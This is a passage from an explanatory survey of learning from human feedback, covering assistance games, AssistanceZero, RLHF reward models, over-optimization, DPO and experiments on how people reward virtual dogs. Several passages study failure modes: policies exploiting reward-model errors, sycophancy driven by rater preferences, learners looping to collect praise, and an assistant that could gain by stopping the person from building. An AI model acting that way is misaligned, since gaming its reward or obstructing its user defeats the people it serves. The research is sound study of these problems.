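| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | 3 hours | 1 | 0.73 |
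| Make the crust, ask, then finish | 2 hours | 1 | 0.81 |

The two-module robot has to choose between the top two rows. Rerunning its learning module every hour wouldn't fix this, because the acting module chooses actions without accounting for future learning, so it has no reason to stop at the crust.

An agent with a single policy can also judge which questions are worth asking. Shah imagines a household robot that asks when Alice likes to eat, what color she would paint the house, and where she would hide if aliens landed. All three answers would reduce its uncertainty about what she wants, but it is likely to need only the first. Similarly, the undecided dog on the two-tile path can go indoors without finding out whether its goal is "reach the house" or "stay on the path", because going indoors is best for the first goal and does no harm under the second.

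That changes if an owner who wants the dog to stay on the path would be upset by muddy paws indoors. Let going in be worth 1 under one goal and −1 under the other, with staying out worth 0, and suppose the dog can wait one step for an answer it can fully trust. If p is its belief that the owner wants it indoors, then

- going in now is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1;
- waiting is worth 0.9p, because the dog goes in only if the answer is yes, and one step late.

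Waiting is better until p reaches about 0.91, so the dog should still wait after one scolding for stepping back (p = 0.90) and go in after two (p = 0.99). This threshold comes from the same calculation as the dog's other actions, so nobody has to program a rule about when to check with the owner.

The single policy can also learn in the middle of a job. Shah's kitchen robot starts with the dirty dishes, which almost anyone would want washed. When it sees the person collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches the mixing bowl. A reward-learning robot would have to watch the person make the whole pie before it could help with the next one.

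In these arguments, Shah and colleagues compare the best possible behavior in the two designs and leave aside how to build a system that achieves it. Shah also separates what a system does from how engineers train it. They could use human feedback to train a system that behaves like either design, so the two readings of feedback can apply at different stages. A training algorithm that treats feedback as reward could, in principle, produce an assistant that treats what its user says as evidence.

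### A building assistant in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a model gains little by asking a clarifying question under ordinary RLHF, because the training rewards a single reply that the rater likes. To test whether assistance games could work at a realistic scale, they built one in a simplified version of Minecraft.

A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint. Each player can move, place a block or break one, giving more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are available at any moment. A correct placement or removal earns one point and a wrong one loses one point. The blueprints come from a collection of houses that people designed, with separate sets for training and testing. There are about 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies.

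Laidlaw and colleagues failed to train a useful assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They paired the assistant with a simulated person who completed about 71% of a house when working alone. The standard version of PPO contributed nothing, and the best of many variants built 7% of the house. The researchers think the reward was too noisy. Early in training the assistant doesn't know the goal, so most of its blocks are wrong, and it learns to let the person do the building. One fix they tried was to reward the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant could then gain by stopping the person from building.

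AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing how to act on that prediction. It builds on AlphaZero, the system that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can use the rules of the game to work out what a move leads to, but an assistant can't, because the reward depends on a blueprint it can't see and the next state depends on what the person does. AssistanceZero's network therefore adds two outputs to AlphaZero's policy and its estimate of how well things are going. One predicts the blueprint, as a probability for each type of block at each location, and the other predicts the person's next action. The search uses these predictions to simulate the next few moves. There are 10^400 possible goals, too many to apply Bayes' rule to each one, so the program relies on the network's trained prediction of the blueprint instead.

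With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well with the search turned off after training, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation when it acts.

An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated person may be useless to a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight human models. Two were trained with reinforcement learning, including one that approximates the Boltzmann formula. They built much faster than real people, predicted people's actions badly and produced the worst assistants. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that imitates people but also searches for good moves. These results are evidence against the reward-rational formula, at least when it has to describe every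 small movement a person makes.

They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modeled on how companies train language models. The "pretraining" assistant learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, much as a coding tool learns to complete code. The "fine-tuned" assistant then learned to imitate an expert human helper. The table shows average results with the chosen human model.

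| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order and without being told which helper was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. Several admired how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the rest.

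The result is impressive for a problem that many researchers had dismissed as intractable, but it doesn't show that AssistanceZero outperforms RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF baseline because a rater can hardly judge whether one step to the left was better than one step up. The fine-tuned assistant also learned by imitating only nine recorded sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero was trained at length in simulation with exact scores based on the hidden blueprint. So part of the gap between them may come from the amount and quality of training rather than the idea of a shared hidden goal.

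The exact scores are also the hardest part to carry over to other tasks. For a chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing a large set of task descriptions, having one language model play a user with one of those tasks, and having another judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. For programming, the goal could be to pass a set of tests that the user can't see. The reward would then depend on whether the assistant completed the task instead of whether the user approved, but only to the extent that the judge or the tests capture what a real user would want.

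### What two learners can guarantee

There is no proof that AssistanceZero will perform well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with such a proof, for a simpler game that repeats over T rounds. In each round, the human has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then get a reward between 0 and 1.

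The measure of success is assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight) − (total reward the players actually got)

With α = 1, the players have to match the best pair. With a smaller α, they only have to match that fraction of its performance. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero.

With 10 preferences and 10 actions for each player, the human and the assistant each have 10^10 policies, which makes 10^20 possible pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching all of them by showing that the problem has a helpful structure. Imagine an owner who can whistle, clap or point, and a dog that has one response to each. The dog's policy is then a menu of responses, and for any wish the owner picks the signal that gets the best result. Adding a response to the menu can only help, but it helps less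 when the menu already has good ones. Mathematicians call this kind of diminishing return submodularity, and efficient methods for such problems reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

The new algorithms carry that figure over to the repeated game, where regret for α = 1 − 1/e grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players start with a shared codebook that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, regret grows roughly as T^(1/2), the best possible rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after a million rounds would be about 0.03 without the codebook and 0.001 with it. In a related game, Hadfield-Menell found that a human who uses actions purely as a code can help a robot learn as well as possible. But he also found that the pair can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the actions differently than the human intended.

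Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than the 63% unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomized algorithms could quickly solve many problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. So "provably optimal" means optimal among algorithms that finish in a reasonable time, and the players may still get only about 63% of the reward that the best pair of policies would earn. This limit is a worst case over all possible games, and a learner may do much better by exploiting patterns such as the regular walls and roofs of houses.

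The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about both players. The assistant must see the reward after each round, which it never does in the usual game. The human must also run a learning algorithm that works out a good pair of policies from the preferences so far, plays the human's half, and changes that half rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Real people might teach this patiently, but the proof doesn't show that they would. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before play begins, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences change in response to earlier rounds. Cobot's users may have had preferences like this, if some of them got bored with the things it had learned they liked.

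## What preference comparisons measure in the training of language models

RLHF is a simpler design than the assistance game, and it uses two of the readings in turn. Engineers first fit a reward model, treating each human judgment as evidence about what people want. They then use the reward model's scores as the reward, which the policy learns to maximize.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that learning from human comparisons could work with large neural networks. A program learning an Atari game needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to reward by hand. So they trained a network to predict people's judgments and used its predictions instead. Contractors provided the training data by watching pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and choosing the better one. With 700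 of these choices, the learner nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. Another 900 choices, collected in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function.

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences. But an ideal assistant in that setting would keep track of its uncertainty about the human's goal, while their learner optimized for its current best estimate of that goal.

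### From choices to scores

The reward model gives each option a score, r. The usual assumption about how scores produce choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the reward-rational formula with two options and β = 1. A reward gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 in A's favor means that 73% of choices go to A, and a gap of 4 means 98%. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people make slips even when one option is obviously better.

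For a language model, A and B are usually two replies to the same prompt. Training then has two stages:

1. Engineers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimize the average of −log P(choice). If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the best fit puts r(A) about 1 above r(B).
2. The language model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

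The choices determine only the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit them equally well.

### What the score leaves out

A single score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In the inverse reward design example, a reward model trained on the garden without a pond would still score a pond, and the second stage would treat that score like any other. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks on different samples of the choices and used the networks' disagreement to decide which clips to show next. But they averaged the networks' outputs to get the reward, so it included no penalty for behavior on which the networks disagreed.

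The score also doesn't show who did the judging. Suppose half the raters always prefer the shorter reply and half the longer. The choices split evenly, so both replies get the same score, as they would if nobody cared about length. Raters often disagree in practice. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two large projects in which raters agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. They also note that many projects recruited raters only from the United States, or only from the United States and Southeast Asia.

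Finally, people can judge only what they can see. The standard reward for the simulated robots penalizes large forces at the joints, which don't show in a video clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty. Similarly, a rater may be unable to tell from a reply whether its sources exist, and may instead prefer the reply that agrees with their own views, which encourages sycophancy.

These gaps matter more as the policy changes, because it starts to produce behavior that no rater has compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one agent learned to play Pong without losing points or scoring any, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

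### Over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a policy can push a reward model's score before the replies get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimized replies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

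They measured how far the optimized policy π had moved from the original π₀ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) × log[π(y) / π₀(y)], summed over all possible replies y

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to replies that are rare under π₀. One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. This gives a KL divergence of about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

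As the policy moved away from the original, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d), with d = √KL

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning the formula has log d in place of the second d. More data and larger reward models gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same distance.

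Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise following bell curves of the same width. Then the gold score would rise, on average, by half as much as the smaller model's score, and optimizing harder would still help. For the gold score to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, perhaps being largest for the unusual replies that heavy optimization finds.

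Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the engineers allow, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The largest of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so each additional candidate helps less than the one before. K limits how strongly the policy can favor the best candidates, and M limits how many candidates anyone can rank. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the original model adds nothing and risks over-optimization.

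Doubling the gain through data alone would require raising the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in M explained only about half. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled replies, but not full policy training.

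In both studies, a reward model took the place of the human judge, so the results measure what is lost in imitating a judge. If people's own judgments are mistaken, even a perfect imitation of them would train the policy toward the wrong behavior.

### Summed reward or regret

The Bradley-Terry model relates choices to scores but doesn't specify what the scores measure. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose between clips of behavior by comparing the total reward within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people also consider where each clip starts and ends.

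The dog is now on a longer path, four steps from the house. Each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so its best possible return from there is −4. In one clip it takes two steps forward, and in another it takes two steps back.

| | Two steps forward | Two steps back |
|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best attainable return at the start | −4 | −4 |
| Best attainable return at the end | −2 | −6 |
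| Regret | 0 | 4 |

Regret is what the clip cost the dog compared with acting as well as possible:

regret = best return at the start − (reward within the clip + best return at the end)

If raters compare summed reward, they should split evenly. If they compare regret, the clips differ by 4, and 98% of raters should choose the one in which the dog walks toward the house, as most owners surely would.

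A clip's regret is also the negative of its summed advantages, if each advantage compares an action with the best possible policy. (COACH instead compares actions with the learner's current policy.) In a task with luck, regret depends on how good the decisions were, while summed reward depends on how they turned out. A clip of someone winning the lottery has high reward but high regret, because buying the ticket was a bad bet. The two models predict the same preference when both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no luck.

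To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the costs and payoffs of driving a delivery van around a grid, then asked them to compare short routes. They kept 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss, −log P(choice), was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people made. Regret describes the choices better than summed reward, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

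With small sets of choices, reward functions fitted with regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with summed reward. With larger sets, both always did, but only after the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

The main weakness of assuming that raters compare summed reward is that adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change their choices between equally long clips. If the reward per step changed from −1 to 1, these raters would make the same choices, but a dog with the new reward would stay out of the house forever. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret are always enough to recover the best policies, while unlimited choices based on summed reward sometimes aren't.

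### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most engineers nonetheless fit their reward models as if people compared summed reward, often with good results. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox and colleagues offer an explanation. If people's choices reflect regret instead, the fitted "reward" estimates the optimal advantage. On the path, it should be 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back, since each step back wastes two steps.

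Maximizing those numbers as reward does no harm. In every state, the best action earns 0 and all others earn less, so the dog earns the most reward by taking the best action each time, whatever the discount factor.

However, comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish rewards of 0 and −2 from rewards of 1.5 and −0.5. With the second pair, every round trip earns 1, so the dog is back in a positive reward cycle. Knox and colleagues compared maximizing the learned numbers over time with taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs with simulated preferences. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total and whether the best policy ended the task. Including clips that continue past the end of the task with a reward of 0 partly resolves the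 ambiguity between such reward pairs, because it pulls the best action's number toward 0.

The same idea gives a better justification for training chatbots one reply at a time, with γ = 0, and requires no change to the code. If raters already consider where each reply is likely to lead, the score is an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is right for the whole conversation. However, raters may not look that far ahead.

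### Asking people to judge differently

If people don't judge the way an algorithm assumes, a designer can change the algorithm or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people judge in the delivery task. They wanted to change how people turned their goals into choices without changing the goals themselves. The table shows whether each method brought people's choices closer to the intended model than a control group's choices were.

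| Method | People per group | Toward summed reward | Toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's summed reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it on one task, then test on another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

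The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by summed reward, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage them to judge by regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the task with random teleports, they asked which path people would prefer "to start with". This wording was meant to draw attention to the expected outcome, but it moved people significantly toward regret instead.

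In practice, designers can't show raters the correct totals, because a designer who knew them wouldn't need the ratings. Designers can teach raters or change the wording, but closer agreement with a preference model doesn't guarantee a better result. People who learned to compare summed reward did so reliably, yet the reward functions fitted to their choices performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to the preference model, which doesn't let choices determine the reward, a problem that better-trained raters can't fix.

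The experiment also shows that a rater's choice depends partly on how the question is asked. Raters of language models work from written guidelines about helpfulness and harm, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that raters interpret these differently. Some raters also change their answers when they know a system will learn from those answers. The researchers suggest treating preference data like survey answers, which depend on how the questions are worded.

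### The KL penalty as Bayes' rule

The evidence reading seems to return in the second stage of RLHF, because of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With the penalty, the policy maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − τ × KL(π‖π₀)

where E is the average over the replies y that π writes, and τ is the strength of the penalty. For simplicity, take a single prompt. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior, meaning a belief after new evidence.

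The KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y), so

J(π) = E[r(y) + τ log π₀(y) − τ log π(y)]

Now define a new distribution over replies,

q(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) + τ log π₀(y) = τ log q(y) + τ log Z. Putting that into J(π) leaves

J(π) = τ log Z − τ × KL(π‖q)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is 0, which happens only when π = q. So q is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through.

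In q, the original model corresponds to the prior belief P(g) in Bayes' rule, exp(r(y)/τ) to P(f | g), and Z to P(f). Suppose the original model writes reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. The best policy then writes B 40% of the time with τ = 1, 65% of the time with τ = 0.5, and almost always with τ = 0.1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as a modest update.

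Without the penalty, the best policy writes only B. Korbak and colleagues call this problem distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. They argue that the Bayesian view explains why the penalty belongs in the objective, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for training language models. As support, they note that maximizing reward without the penalty degrades the text, while some methods that aim for a target distribution without maximizing reward work well.

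The penalty may matter less in practice than this suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

We also learn little about intent from the equivalence. The unknown in q is which reply to write, not what someone wants, as it was for the dog on the path and its owner. The formula uses the reward model as a fixed set of numbers, whether or not they represent the raters' wishes. If the reward were the number of exclamation marks in a reply, the best policy would still be a Bayesian posterior. If the reward model gives a bad reply too high a score, the update makes that reply more likely, and no later step checks the score.

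Korbak and colleagues explicitly take the reward model as given. Evidence about people enters RLHF when engineers fit the reward model, and the KL penalty adds no more. The penalty limits how far the policy can follow the reward model's mistakes, but it limits useful changes just as much.

### Skipping the reward model

The formula for q has a practical use, because it also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

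r(y) = τ log[q(y)/π₀(y)] + τ log Z

Z is the same for two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference between their scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to write the probability of a choice in terms of the policy alone:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]))

Engineers then adjust the language model itself to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. If 73% of raters prefer B in the same pair of replies, and τ = 1, the best fit multiplies the odds of writing B by about 2.7. This raises B's probability from 20% to 40%, as the two-stage method did.

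This method, called DPO, still aims at the policy that maximizes a reward with a KL penalty, although it looks like a pure case of the evidence reading because it only fits a model to people's choices. The reward is now implicit in the policy's probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler and more stable training. Keeping the stages separate also has advantages. Kaufmann and colleagues note that engineers can then test a reward model on its own and train the policy on examples that nobody has labeled.

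*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) does something similar for tasks with many steps, but assumes that people compare regret. It uses a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the learner for varying its actions. There, the optimal advantage of an action equals the logarithm of the probability that the best policy takes it, multiplied by a constant. The sum of advantages in a clip therefore becomes a sum of log-probabilities, so the learner can fit its policy directly to people's choices. For example, two clips might each show a single step from the same tile, one forward and one back. If the constant is 1 and 90% of owners prefer the step forward, the fitted policy makes that step nine times as likely as the step back. Like Advise, this method avoids positive reward cycles.

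*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) argues that this approach is preferable because regret describes people's choices better and reinforcement learning on a learned reward is computationally difficult.

But removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that models trained with DPO and related methods also get worse as they move away from the original model. When GPT-4 judged the replies, the results fit the formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Smaller models and models that had to stay close to the original relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the original, but it didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

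## How people actually reward and punish learners

A learner that maximizes feedback over time needs a teacher who uses feedback as an incentive, while one that treats it as advice or evidence needs a teacher who uses it to communicate. Ho and colleagues ran seven experiments with over 700 people to find out how people tend to use feedback.

### Two kinds of teacher

A teacher who uses rewards as incentives has to consider how they add up over a whole route, because the learner will take the route with the highest total reward. If the rewards are messages instead, the teacher only has to get each comment right. A positive reward cycle, which is a loop the learner can repeat to keep gaining reward, is therefore a mistake when rewards are incentives but harmless when they are messages.

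The experiments used a three-by-three garden of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, so the correct route is up, up, right, right. The other four tiles are flowerbeds. The dog can also walk a six-step loop, which follows the path for three steps, goes down through two flowerbeds and returns to the start. The table shows the rewards and punishments three simple owners would give for this loop, using only +1, 0 and −1.

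| Part of the walk | Rewards only entering the house, punishes flowerbeds | Comments on whether each step is correct | Approves of any step onto the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps along the path | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Two steps into flowerbeds | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| One step back onto the path | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total for the loop | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| One step forward on the path, then one back | 0 | 0 | +2 |

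Ho and colleagues prove that if a loop yields more reward than the correct route, and the feedback never changes, no reward-maximizing learner will settle on the correct route. The owner can always fix this by giving less praise along the way or by punishing wrong steps more.

But a cycle doesn't prove that the teacher meant to send messages. The programmers whose simulated bicycle circled its starting point were trying to set incentives, and they created a cycle by accident. So it matters whether people realize that the dog would gain reward by repeating the loop, and what they do when they see the dog exploit it.

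### Twenty-four dogs, one step each

In the first experiment, 39 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk helped train a "school" of 24 virtual dogs. Each dog took a single step, and together the dogs covered every possible step in the garden. The worker rated each step on a slider much like the one in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, scored from −1 for a shock to +1 for treats. Since every dog was new, its past behavior couldn't affect the rating.

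Afterwards the workers said which sequences of feedback a dog would prefer to getting nothing. Of the 39 workers, 25 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises, and 32 thought so when a third praise was added. They were evenly split on a shock followed by a biscuit. Ho and colleagues used these answers to check for loops that the dog would like, without deciding for themselves how many praises make up for a shock. By this test, 36 of the 39 workers had created at least one.

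The numerical ratings led to the same conclusion. The six-step loop earned +1.20 on average. When the researchers calculated the reward-maximizing behavior for a dog with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the dog returned to a tile it had already visited under 38 of the 39 sets of ratings. Knox and Stone had found cycles in a similar share of their trainers' reward models, and attributed them largely to people giving more reward than punishment. But the average rating in this experiment was −0.03, so people can create cycles even when their ratings aren't positive on average.

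A statistical grouping of the workers' ratings produced two large clusters and a few smaller ones. In one large cluster, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the message hypothesis predicts. In the other, 16 people approved of any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, which neither hypothesis had predicted. Ho and colleagues had earlier analyzed the same data with a different measure of similarity and found two clusters of 17 people each, so the exact sizes depend on the method. They found only one person whose feedback looked like a set of incentives.

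Most of the second group understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned the house when describing what the dog should learn. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or expected the dog to know a path from a flowerbed already.

This second pattern also causes problems for interpretations of feedback other than reward. If the owner gives a biscuit for stepping forward and another for stepping back, a short-sighted learner such as TAMER has no reason to prefer either step, and Advise would treat both steps as correct. A learner that infers goals could work out that the owner cares about which tiles the dog walks on, but it would still have to learn about the house from the final step. People might become stricter if they watched one dog wander up and down the path, but they couldn't do that in this experiment.

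The slider also mixed physical rewards with words. People might have used the physical options, such as a biscuit, as incentives and the verbal ones, such as "good dog", as messages. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new workers. Half had a purely physical scale, with a shock, a tap, a rub and a biscuit. The other half had only scoldings and praise, each in two strengths. Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one. People seem to use physical and verbal feedback in much the same way.

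### Praise for a dog that has learned

A teacher who wants to set incentives might still praise every good step at first and stop once the dog knows the route. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog over eight "days". The dog's improvement was programmed in advance, but all the trainers thought it was responding to their feedback. The dog walked the route perfectly on days 6 and 7, and the six-step loop on day 8.

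The loop still gave the dog +0.67 on average. Praise for correct steps declined slightly from day to day but stayed well above zero. The trainers could tell how good the dog had become, since their daily ratings of its ability closely tracked the error rate in its program (average correlation 0.95). So their continued praise wasn't due to a belief that the dog was still a beginner.

Another 41 people trained a dog that was perfect for seven straight days. When it walked the loop on day 12, it earned +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Correct steps before the house still earned 0.43 on average, a little less than a "good dog".

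This is weaker evidence for the message hypothesis than the first experiment. Once praise has fallen to 0.43, one ordinary scolding (−0.5) for each step back gives pacing up and down the path a negative total reward. Ho and colleagues reply that they tested only one loop on that day, that others may still have earned a positive total, and that someone trying to remove cycles could have done so much sooner. The fading praise also fits the idea that feedback signals an advantage, but only partly, because people were still praising correct steps after a perfect week.

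### When the dog exploits the praise

In the last three experiments, the learners actually learned. Ho and colleagues wrote six algorithms and assigned 30 people to each, for a total of 180 people per experiment.

Four of the algorithms maximized reward. Two learned by trial and error, and two could plan ahead using the layout of the garden. In each pair, one algorithm started with optimistic estimates for steps it hadn't tried. The remaining two algorithms treated feedback as signals about the target policy. One started with all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely. The other included only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were worth +1, 0 or −1.

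Before recruiting anyone, the researchers tested the algorithms with simulated teachers. A teacher who set incentives eventually taught all six algorithms by rewarding arrival at the house and punishing steps into the flowerbeds or back along the path. A teacher who commented on each step succeeded mainly with the signal readers. Setting incentives was therefore safer for a teacher who didn't know what kind of learner they had. The human teachers had a reason to look for a strategy that worked, because they expected a bonus based on how well the learner later did by itself.

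Training lasted ten days, with at most ten steps a day. In the first experiment, the dog took a random step one time in five. The second experiment removed these random steps to make the dog's behavior easier to interpret. In the third, the learner was Alex, a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without getting mud on a white carpet.

People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the whole task to learners that read feedback as a signal. Reward maximizers typically kept collecting praise along the path instead of finishing the task. In all three experiments, the maximizers that could plan did worse overall than those that learned by trial and error. Knox and Stone had already suspected that better planning could hurt a reward maximizer, after seeing a cruder planner beat a better one.

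Teachers of reward maximizers praised correct steps before the house about as much as teachers of signal readers did, even though this praise was causing the trouble. In the first experiment, maximizers that planned got slightly more of it than those that didn't.

This makes it harder to blame the cycles on carelessness, since the teachers watched the learner turn back from the door and kept praising it. They may still have been trying to set incentives and, with at most 100 signals, not worked out why they were failing. The comparison also covers only praise for correct steps. Knox and Stone's trainers punished more when their robots were far-sighted, so people may respond to a cycling learner by getting stricter about bad steps while still rewarding good ones. The experiments are strong evidence that ordinary feedback suits a learner that interprets it as signals, but weaker evidence of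 what the teachers intended.

They also don't show which algorithm a designer should use. None of the six was a short-sighted learner like TAMER, which is immune to reward cycles. Each day also ended at the house, whereas Knox and Stone's far-sighted robots did better when the task restarted after the goal. Restarting would solve the problem under the table's second owner. Under the third, a dog could earn as much by pacing up and down the path as by taking the correct route, so restarting would help only if reaching the house earned something extra.

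The setting was also simple. A nine-tile garden has few places to go wrong, and giving treats or shocks to an imaginary dog had no real consequences. The learners had no wishes of their own, whereas a real dog may want to dig in the flowerbeds, and its owner may then need to give it an incentive as well as a message. Ho and colleagues accept that people probably mix the two strategies in many situations. They also point out that a biscuit is a natural sign for "correct" only because dogs like biscuits.

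### Hints and encouragement

People also use feedback to communicate things unrelated to the learner's last action. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Sophie used Q-learning with a discount factor γ = 0.75. The trainers used a mouse to send it any value from −1 to +1, and they could click on an object to attach a message to it. The instructions described these messages as feedback.

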